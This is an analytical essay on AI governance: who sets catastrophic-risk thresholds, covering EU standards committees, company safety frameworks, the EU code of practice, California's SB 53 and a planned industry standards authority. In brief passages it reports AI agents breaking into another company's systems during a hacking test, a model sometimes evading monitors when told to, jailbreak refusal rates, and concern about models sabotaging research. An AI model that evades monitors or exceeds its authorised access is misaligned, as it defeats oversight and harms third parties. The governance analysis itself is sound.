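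Another weakness is that the standards mostly prescribe steps rather than results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every step for finding bias in its data and still sell a system that discriminates. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that standards about process make it harder to enforce a result.

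### The case for the committees

Even ETUC's Natalia Giorgi accepts that legislators could not write all these details themselves without making the law unmanageably complex. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies should help write the rules because they will be the main users. Consensus also has practical value. David Filip, who leads an international working group on trustworthy AI and takes part in JTC 21, told Galvagna that a standard reflecting all the affected interests is less likely to meet objections later.

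The strongest point in the defence is that a public authority examines each standard before it gains legal effect, which OSHA did not do with ACGIH's list. For example, the Commission has refused to cite a lift standard that allowed buttons with too little colour contrast for visually impaired people. Employees of five dominant lift manufacturers had drafted most of it.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, largely accepted this defence after Corporate Europe Observatory complained about JTC 21. In a decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration, concluded that the substance of the standards is meaningfully reviewed before approval, and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision covers only the Commission's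 conduct, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private organisations.

Review works well when the law gives the reviewer something definite to check. In the lift case, the Commission could compare the buttons with a legal requirement of accessibility, but an "acceptable" risk to fundamental rights gives it no such benchmark. The Commission's checklist makes the difficulty worse, because a standard must not interpret the law or leave room for arbitrary choices. A committee would be interpreting the law if it put a number on "acceptable", and would leave room for arbitrary choices if it didn't define the word.

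JTC 21's experts have mostly avoided choosing a number. Ansgar Koene, another representative of the British standards body, told Galvagna that they "dance around" such questions because they feel they have no right to decide them. They write procedures and record-keeping rules instead, so that public authorities can check a system against thresholds those authorities have set. But in many cases no authority has set any, so, as with ICRP's dose limits, it is hard to find anyone who decided how much risk to allow.

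This restraint is consistent with how the EU says the system should work. The Commission has given the maximum permitted exposure to a hazard as an example of a political choice that belongs to lawmakers, and EU law on leisure boats sets the permitted noise in decibels. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes going further, by barring standards from defining ethical values or fundamental rights. A ban would protect parliament's role only if parliament then answered those questions itself, which it avoided doing when it wrote "acceptable" into the AI Act.

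### Could such a committee fix catastrophic-risk lines?

In one respect, catastrophic risk would suit JTC 21 better than fundamental rights do. Filip told Galvagna that a technical committee can work out how to minimise the number of workers a machine kills, but not how much loss of privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury. Deaths from a biological weapon are more like the workers' deaths than the loss of privacy. Engineers could therefore standardise a test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but the committee's members have been unwilling to set the kind of limit such a test needs.

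They would also be too slow. European standards take six years on average, and The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut this to four. Its proposal of October 2026 would also let other standards organisations take part. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so even a four-year process could finish long after the models it was meant for had left the market.

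*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, offers the most developed proposal for dividing the work. They interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with international AI standards, and used fairness in large language models as their case study. The International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO) takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard. Interviewees said wider participation had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened points others had nearly settled. They also described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI as largely absent from the committees, which therefore lack some of the expertise their defenders claim for them.

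Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-understood ones such as general risk management, and that newer organisations should write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, including methods for testing models. These newer organisations include industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and the safety institutes that several governments have set up. Formal bodies would work with them instead of competing.

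This is a sensible way to keep tests up to date, but it does not settle who should choose a threshold. Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies had to cooperate on internet standards for their products to work together. AI safety standards mainly protect other people, so companies have less reason to make them strict without outside pressure. An industry group that wrote its own leading-edge thresholds would have the same weakness. A test for dangerous biological knowledge may need revising with each new model, but how much risk of a deadly epidemic the public will accept does not change every few months. A slower and more representative body could decide that level of risk.

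*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) addresses the choice of members more directly. It rates three possible groups, all including government safety institutes. Its criteria include responsiveness, meaning keeping pace with the technology, and legitimacy, meaning broad involvement and the endorsement of the relevant countries. This use of legitimacy is close to input legitimacy.

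| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the EU and ten mostly rich, US-aligned countries that signed a 2024 declaration in Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the first group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Worldwide, through ISO and its sister body for electrical standards | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

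The ratings are Fort's own judgements, and the table is harsher than the text, where Fort suggests that exclusivity might only "slightly" reduce the first group's legitimacy. Its members would also be public institutions, which answer to governments in a way CEN and CENELEC do not. Fort chooses this group to set thresholds because like-minded countries have similar values and appetites for risk, so they could agree quickly.

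That reasoning conflicts with Scharpf's view that the need for legitimacy grows with the stakes. Safety thresholds would have far graver consequences than methods for studying a model's inner workings, yet Fort assigns them to the least representative group. That group can agree more easily partly because the countries most likely to object are absent, but an epidemic that began with a badly drawn threshold would reach those countries too. Fort suggests that the group could later submit its standards to ISO for worldwide adoption, but the rest of the world would then have a say only after the group had chosen the threshold and perhaps begun to use it.

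## AI companies' own thresholds and the EU code of practice

Companies that build frontier models have already set their own risk thresholds, while committees and safety institutes discuss who should set them. Anthropic published the first policy setting such thresholds in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do the same at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, none of them Chinese.

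The policies go by different names but work in much the same way. A company describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it.

### Three versions of a biological-weapons line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its first biological threshold at models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to models that give "low to medium resourced actors" enough ability to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

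Each company wrote its own threshold, and its own officers decide whether a model has crossed it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may change the policy | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust | The company, with advice from an internal safety group | The company, after review by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
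| Who accepts the remaining risk | The chief executive and the scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by the safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal "governance function" that the policy does not name |
| Outside checks | A roughly yearly review of procedure; a review of the risk analysis in limited cases | Testing by others if the company thinks a model warrants it and testers are available | Outside experts "as needed" |
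| What crossing the line leads to | The company keeps or strengthens its existing safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No general release until the governance function accepts the remaining risk |

Anthropic's trust is the most unusual of these arrangements. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and help to choose its directors. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and veto its choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). Without such a demand, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

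None of the three thresholds includes a probability, and "significantly" and "meaningful" are as hard to quantify as ACGIH's "nearly all workers". This is partly excusable, because nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to estimate a coefficient like ICRP's. But two honest testers could still disagree about whether the same results put a model over the threshold.

OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare its model with whatever was already on the market, and each new release would make the next one look harmless. But both companies' policies, like Anthropic's, allow comparisons with rivals' models later, when the company decides how strong its safeguards must be. Google may treat weaker safeguards on a rival's similar model as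 evidence that its own release adds little danger. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without equivalent protection, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and finds that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Anthropic's board and trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison.

Under its stricter first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version replaced this commitment with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises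 to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, because no competitor would then take its place.

The argument is reasonable for any one company, but every competitor can make it too. If they all do, none of them will stop, and a threshold meant to limit each company becomes advice to an industry that cannot coordinate to follow it.

Anthropic has also rewritten its policy often, with nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. Frequent revision suits a fast-changing technology, and the company publishes every change, but it also lets the company move a line as a model approaches it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats that its higher security standard had to protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but no outside body had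 to agree to it.

### What happened when a model crossed a line

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in August 2026, when one of the company's models met the Critical threshold for hacking. The framework has this level as well as the High one, and a model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. An online critique of the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that this threshold sounded extremely high, but the model met it within seventeen months.

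On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks. That pause also followed an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test for OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

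OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and declared its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI held back training runs, encrypted copies of the model, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. A company without a written threshold might have done less. But OpenAI itself found that the model had crossed the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still promising to do so.

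The framework gives no figure for how well the safeguards must work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor. About one request in twelve therefore got past the model's own refusals, although separate filters and monitoring might have stopped it. The 2025 critique had called it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice, and the Astra announcements did not clarify this. They did disclose, in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. In Schmidt's terms this is good transparency with little accountability, because readers who thought the remaining risk too high had no forum that could send the decision back.

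### The Frontier Model Forum

Six of the twelve companies on METR's list (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit established in 2023. Each of the six has a representative on the board, and at least four of these representatives work in policy or public affairs, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Members' fees fund the Forum, which took in $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. A firm can join only if it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Producers therefore hold all the board seats, whereas ANSI's traditional test for safety standards would give them no more than a third.

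The Frontier Model Forum's most useful work is probably technical. It publishes reports on how to test models and organise safeguards, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities. It also runs a research fund set up with philanthropic donors. One grant paid for a 322-question test on practical problems in virology, which any safety team or regulator can use. In the Forum's latest project, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The scale combines how much dangerous ability a trick unlocks with how easy it is to find and use. Outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026, after which the Forum will decide on changes in consultation with its members.

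The AI industry has come closest to a shared risk line in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which describes an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities call for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. The wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds suggests this consensus is real. The Forum consulted outside biosafety experts about it, but the people who would be exposed to an epidemic took no part. A consensus among producers is also weak evidence that a line is strict enough.

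The Forum also cannot make anyone follow it. Members must have safety processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, but the Forum does not decide when they should. It doesn't inspect models before release or issue fines. An expelled member could keep selling its models, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA has to close most of its business. xAI and NVIDIA have published policies without belonging to the Forum.

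### A thousand participants and a blank space

The European Union tried to involve far more people. The AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models show compliance by following a code of practice, and the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, including companies, academics, campaign groups and rights holders. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led four working groups and drafted the code. They published three drafts and collected comments on each. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. It took ten months to produce, compared with 41 months for the first European standard for high-risk AI.

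Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office could justify this because only the developers knew how their systems worked and would have to follow the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued that the arrangement gave large technology companies a structural advantage, while civil-society groups were mostly limited to written comments and large online meetings. Campaigners and some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also objected when the third draft made assessing several risks to fundamental rights optional. The final code requires every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, but they have more freedom to decide which ones matter.

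Industry had the opposite complaint. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code.

The safety chapter requires each signatory to define "risk tiers" for its models, mainly by what the models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The signatory must also explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. The code therefore requires a company to have a line and justify it to the AI Office, but lets the company choose where the line goes.

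OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May as its response to the EU code of practice. The framework's second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High threshold of the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, and its third tier repeats the Critical one. OpenAI had written both thresholds in April 2025, three months before the code was finished. A thousand participants had discussed how companies should manage such risks, but OpenAI ended up with the line it already had.

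The consultation changed the list of risks. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. The code brought it back as harmful manipulation. But OpenAI's new document sets out no tiers for this risk, calls the approach exploratory, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true, since it is hard to test in a laboratory whether a model could swing an election, but the public still has no threshold for the one risk that the code made OpenAI add.

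Most of what the thousand participants did counts as throughput under Schmidt's division. They could comment on the text but not vote on it, and they had no part in setting the tiers that companies wrote afterwards. The code mainly contributes accountability. The AI Office can question a company's reasoning, and under the AI Act the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. No such forum oversaw the companies' voluntary policies. The code still has the weakness that troubled the committees on high-risk AI. An official who wants to reject a company's idea of an acceptable risk has no public number to compare it with.

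### California's law

California took a similar approach in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). Developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change to it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires reports of serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

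In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the thinking behind California's law. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers may lock in useless rules if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Disclosure gives them better evidence for the next law. New York and Illinois have adopted similar measures. Singer and colleagues think that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, since otherwise the state would mostly be relying on trust.

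One of the report's writers moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers moved to OpenAI, both after finishing their work on it. The moves are no reason to dismiss the report's analysis, but they show that companies and their overseers recruit from the same small pool of people.

SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is a gain, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework takes less legal risk with a vague threshold than with an exact one. OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that meets California's requirement, while its rule about halting development at the Critical level is in the older *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. The voluntary policies still have some legal weight, because the law forbids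 misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

The law also set a much lower bar for catastrophe than OpenAI had. The *Preparedness Framework* covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's legal framework, following the statute, covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet the biological threshold has the same wording in both. This may be reasonable, because a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 50 people or 5,000. But the identical wording suggests that the law's definition of catastrophe had little influence on where the company set its threshold.

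### What the companies know and what they stand to gain

The best case for company thresholds is that developers know more about their models, have more access to them and can act faster than outsiders. A developer can test a model during training, with safeguards off, and compare it with unreleased versions that no outsider has seen. OpenAI publicly warned about Astra within days of getting test results. No standards committee could have done that, and a government agency would have needed the model and the staff to test it. The companies also started this work before any law required it, and their documents became a basis for the laws in California, New York and the EU, as GovAI points out.

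These advantages mainly help companies measure risk. A company that knows how much its model can help a novice make a pathogen has no special knowledge of how much of that help the public should tolerate. It also loses money whenever it decides that the public should tolerate less than its model provides. Chemical makers were in this position when they supplied the evidence behind workplace limits, but they had to persuade a separate committee.

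Measurement also involves judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing an extra report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. That was cautious, but it matters more who makes the assessment as the test becomes more subjective.

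Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, but a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how much they depend on the companies they evaluate. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also feared that the affair had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

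A company has to restrict some information about models that can break into computer systems, but an evaluator has to be able to ask awkward questions of the people who know the answers. When the company alone decides what its employees can share, they may reasonably share less than they are allowed to, and the evaluator will not know what they left out. A legal right to information would protect an evaluator better than good relations with the staff do.

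Better procedure would not remove the whole objection. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, examines technology companies that have copied public institutions, above all Meta, whose Oversight Board reviews decisions about online posts much as a court would. He finds that such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify its power to make them: "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, so his claim is partly a prediction that people will resist rules they had no part in making. Most people have never heard of a capability threshold, and they may not resist one until something goes wrong. As a point about normative legitimacy, though, his argument also applies to Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's board committee, because the companies created both.

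Anthropic accepts in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each leading developer has made an adequate case for the safety of its systems. It suggests that national regulators might do this or, in the shorter term, standard-setting organisations or auditors through voluntary arrangements.

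## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic is helping to plan one such body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which it reportedly intends to launch with Google and OpenAI by early 2027. The three companies have said little about it in public, so most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The idea began with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted the government to supervise it. The companies now reportedly plan to do without a supervisor.

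### From a supervised body to an unsupervised one

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July 2026. In June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that officials were by then discussing voluntary release standards with AI companies.

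In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for a standards body modelled on FINRA. AI companies would provide most of its funding, the federal government would oversee it, and its staff would test the most capable models before release. He hoped to have it running by the end of the year.

The White House was interested at first. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials were reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The SEC would have supervised the new body, as it does FINRA. Kahn explains that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. This made the SEC a legally convenient choice, although its expertise is in securities.

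Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. Opposition from other technology companies probably contributed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had also opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the reporting. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

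The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported on 13 September that the three companies had been in talks. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a body derived from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

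In a separate arrangement with the White House, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and independent audits at the end of September. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. In December the companies agreed that each would hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These promises are also voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

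In early December, the companies' target date for launching the authority had not yet passed. The accord partly overlaps with the planned authority, since both rely on outside auditors. Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had resisted a new regulator, have signed the accord.

### The proposed powers

| | Hassabis's essay, July | Reported plan for the authority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Federal government | None |
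| Definition of a frontier model | A score above thresholds on benchmarks that the body chooses and updates | The authority would set the standards and benchmarks |
| Testing before release | The body tests, with federal agencies and national laboratories; companies share models up to 30 days ahead | The authority supports testing by third parties; the working group has not decided whether it should also run tests |
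| After release | Companies work with the body on critical vulnerabilities | Companies report safety and security incidents under common rules |
| Auditors | The body encourages independent auditors to enter the field | The authority sets their qualifications and certifies them |
| If a model fails | Nothing binding at first; later, no release on the US market | Not set out |

Everything in the right-hand column comes from The Information's anonymous sources. OpenAI has confirmed only the joint work and its origin in Hassabis's proposal. According to 李, the authority would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. That could matter a good deal, because promises such as OpenAI's to "sufficiently minimize" a risk are hard to check.

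The benchmarks would determine which models the authority assesses. They would not be risk lines, because a model can be highly capable and still safe to release. The risk line would be the test result at which a model fails. Hassabis writes that frontier models would eventually have to pass an assessment, but he doesn't explain what passing means or who should decide how much danger is too much.

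Choosing the benchmarks would still give the authority considerable power, because it would be deciding whom it regulates. It could exempt a rival's model by setting the cut-off just above the model's score, or bring it in by setting the cut-off just below. General benchmarks could also miss a specialised model that is poor at most tasks but very good at designing viruses. FINRA has no comparable power, because Congress decided which firms must join.

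Hassabis wrote that companies would share models for review "up to 30 days before release", so a company could comply by handing over its model three days before launch. Kahn describes the review period as at least 30 days, which would be much stricter. A full month would sometimes matter. OpenAI, for example, released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might have reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

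A review before release would also come too late for dangers that arise inside a company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, without any public release. A review on Hassabis's timetable would not have caught this, but a body with continuous access to internal models might have.

### Who would take part

Nearly everyone has a stake in thresholds for biological weapons or hacking, but three companies have so far chosen who helps to plan the authority. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most board members to be independent, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Such a board could stand up to the companies better than the Frontier Model Forum's, on which producers hold every seat. But its independent members would be chosen for their expertise and have no duty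 to represent the public, and Hassabis doesn't say who would appoint them.

Most of the people under discussion for the top posts are also well-connected Americans. 李 lists the former White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Another candidate is Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who advised the White House on AI until June. The companies have reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Some of the others may not know they are on the list.

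Two candidates for scientific adviser have ties that show how hard it is to find independent experts in this field. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates frontier models, and would advise a body that certifies evaluators. Paul Christiano advises the government's testing centre but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, and excluding everyone with such ties might leave few experts. The authority could still exclude them from particular decisions, as ACGIH's conflict rules now allow.

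AI companies would fund the authority. If its three founders shared the cost equally, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. FINRA has thousands of members, so none of them has that kind of leverage. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

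Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, will probably not be part of the first round of assessments, 李 reports. The authority could bring them in later if their models became capable enough, and they might then have to follow standards they had no part in writing. Their absence would also leave a gap in safety. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control.

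Some competitors see the plan as an attempt to keep them out. The chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process, while startups would find it much harder. Cohere and Meta have an obvious interest in raising this objection, but Hydrolevel also had an interest in complaining about the boiler code, and Hydrolevel was right. Hassabis's plan would exempt any model below the frontier, so a small startup would face no new costs until it became a serious rival, when a body founded and funded by its competitors would judge its model.

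Other countries would have no say either, although an epidemic or a cyberattack could easily reach them. Hassabis hopes an American body would be a starting point for international standards. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allied governments would accept a body funded by American industry as the arbiter, and they want seats for those governments from the start. The body would also compete with parallel efforts by the G7, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations, which CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes as a "cacophony". Kahn observes that no standard tied to commercial release would reach a model that a government built for its own military.

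Developers can refuse the authority's rules with little consequence for now, but that would change if large customers, insurers or government buyers began to insist on certification.

### What the authority would lose without the SEC

Under the throughput test, the authority is most likely to do well on efficacy, particularly if it updates its model tests about every three months, as Hassabis suggests. The public alternative, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. Some members of the companies' working group also think the centre has too few resources for the testing that frontier models now need.

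The authority would be much weaker on accountability. FINRA's safeguards come largely from Congress and the SEC, and an unsupervised body could reproduce only some of them.

| FINRA's safeguard | What the authority could do instead |
|---|---|
| Congress makes membership compulsory | Hope that customers or insurers demand certification |
| The SEC publishes important rules for comment and can reject or change them | Publish its own drafts, with nobody outside able to reject them |
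| An SEC order requires public board members, and the SEC must approve changes to the by-laws | Write public seats into its charter and give an outsider a veto over changes |
| Firms can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a court | Offer arbitration in its contracts with members |
| Expulsion closes most of a firm's business | Expel a developer, which could go on selling its models |

The founders could make some of these promises binding by contract, but the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. If three companies controlled the authority's charter, they could give industry a majority on its board by agreeing among themselves, whereas FINRA would need the SEC's permission to make the same change to its own board.

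An appeals process would also have to serve more people than FINRA's does. A developer whose model failed would want the decision reviewed, which arbitration could do. Someone who believed the authority had passed a dangerous model would have a stronger reason for a quick review, because the release might be irreversible. Hassabis does not mention an appeal for either, or a duty to publish reasons.

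Enforcement is the least developed part of the plan. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, who helped to draft the EU code of practice, sees practical reasons to start with voluntary rules but wants a precise plan for making them compulsory. Only a legislature could carry out such a plan. Even FINRA, which has legal backing, can be reluctant to act. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms thought at least 13 qualified.

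The authority would face government pressure even without a supervisor. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, recounts that Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. The September accord then approved regular meetings at which the companies could set safety standards. Austin thinks this approval looks like a soft waiver of antitrust law. The next morning, the head of the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. Officials could use that investigation to discourage a strict threshold without publishing a reason or holding a vote, whereas the SEC has to give its reasons when it rejects a FINRA rule.

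The authority could not publish everything it learned, because some of it, such as a full account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen, would be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues suggest public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government. The authority could still publish its thresholds, its members' interests and the reasons for each decision. The planning has been much less open. It involves a private working group whose discussions reach the public mainly through leaks.

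### What fifty releases without a catastrophe would prove

Suppose the authority reviews 50 models, their developers release them all, and no catastrophe follows. Let *p* be the chance that any one release leads to a catastrophe, and assume that it is the same for every release and that the releases are independent. The chance of 50 releases without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

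(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The rule of three, a shortcut statisticians often use, puts the bound at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. For 50 releases without a catastrophe, that is 6%. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out a risk of nearly 6% per release. Bringing the bound down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, or 60 years at 50 releases a year.

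The record would also do little to distinguish a careful authority from a careless one. If each release carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 under a careful authority and 1 in 100 under a careless one, the chance of a clean record after 50 releases would be 95% under the careful authority and 61% under the careless one. A clean record would be only about 1.6 times as likely under the careful authority.

Even this calculation favours the authority. Each generation of models is more capable than the last, so 50 safe releases are weaker evidence about the next one than the formula implies. Someone might misuse a downloaded model years after its release. And a clean record might mean only that nobody had tried to use the models for an attack.

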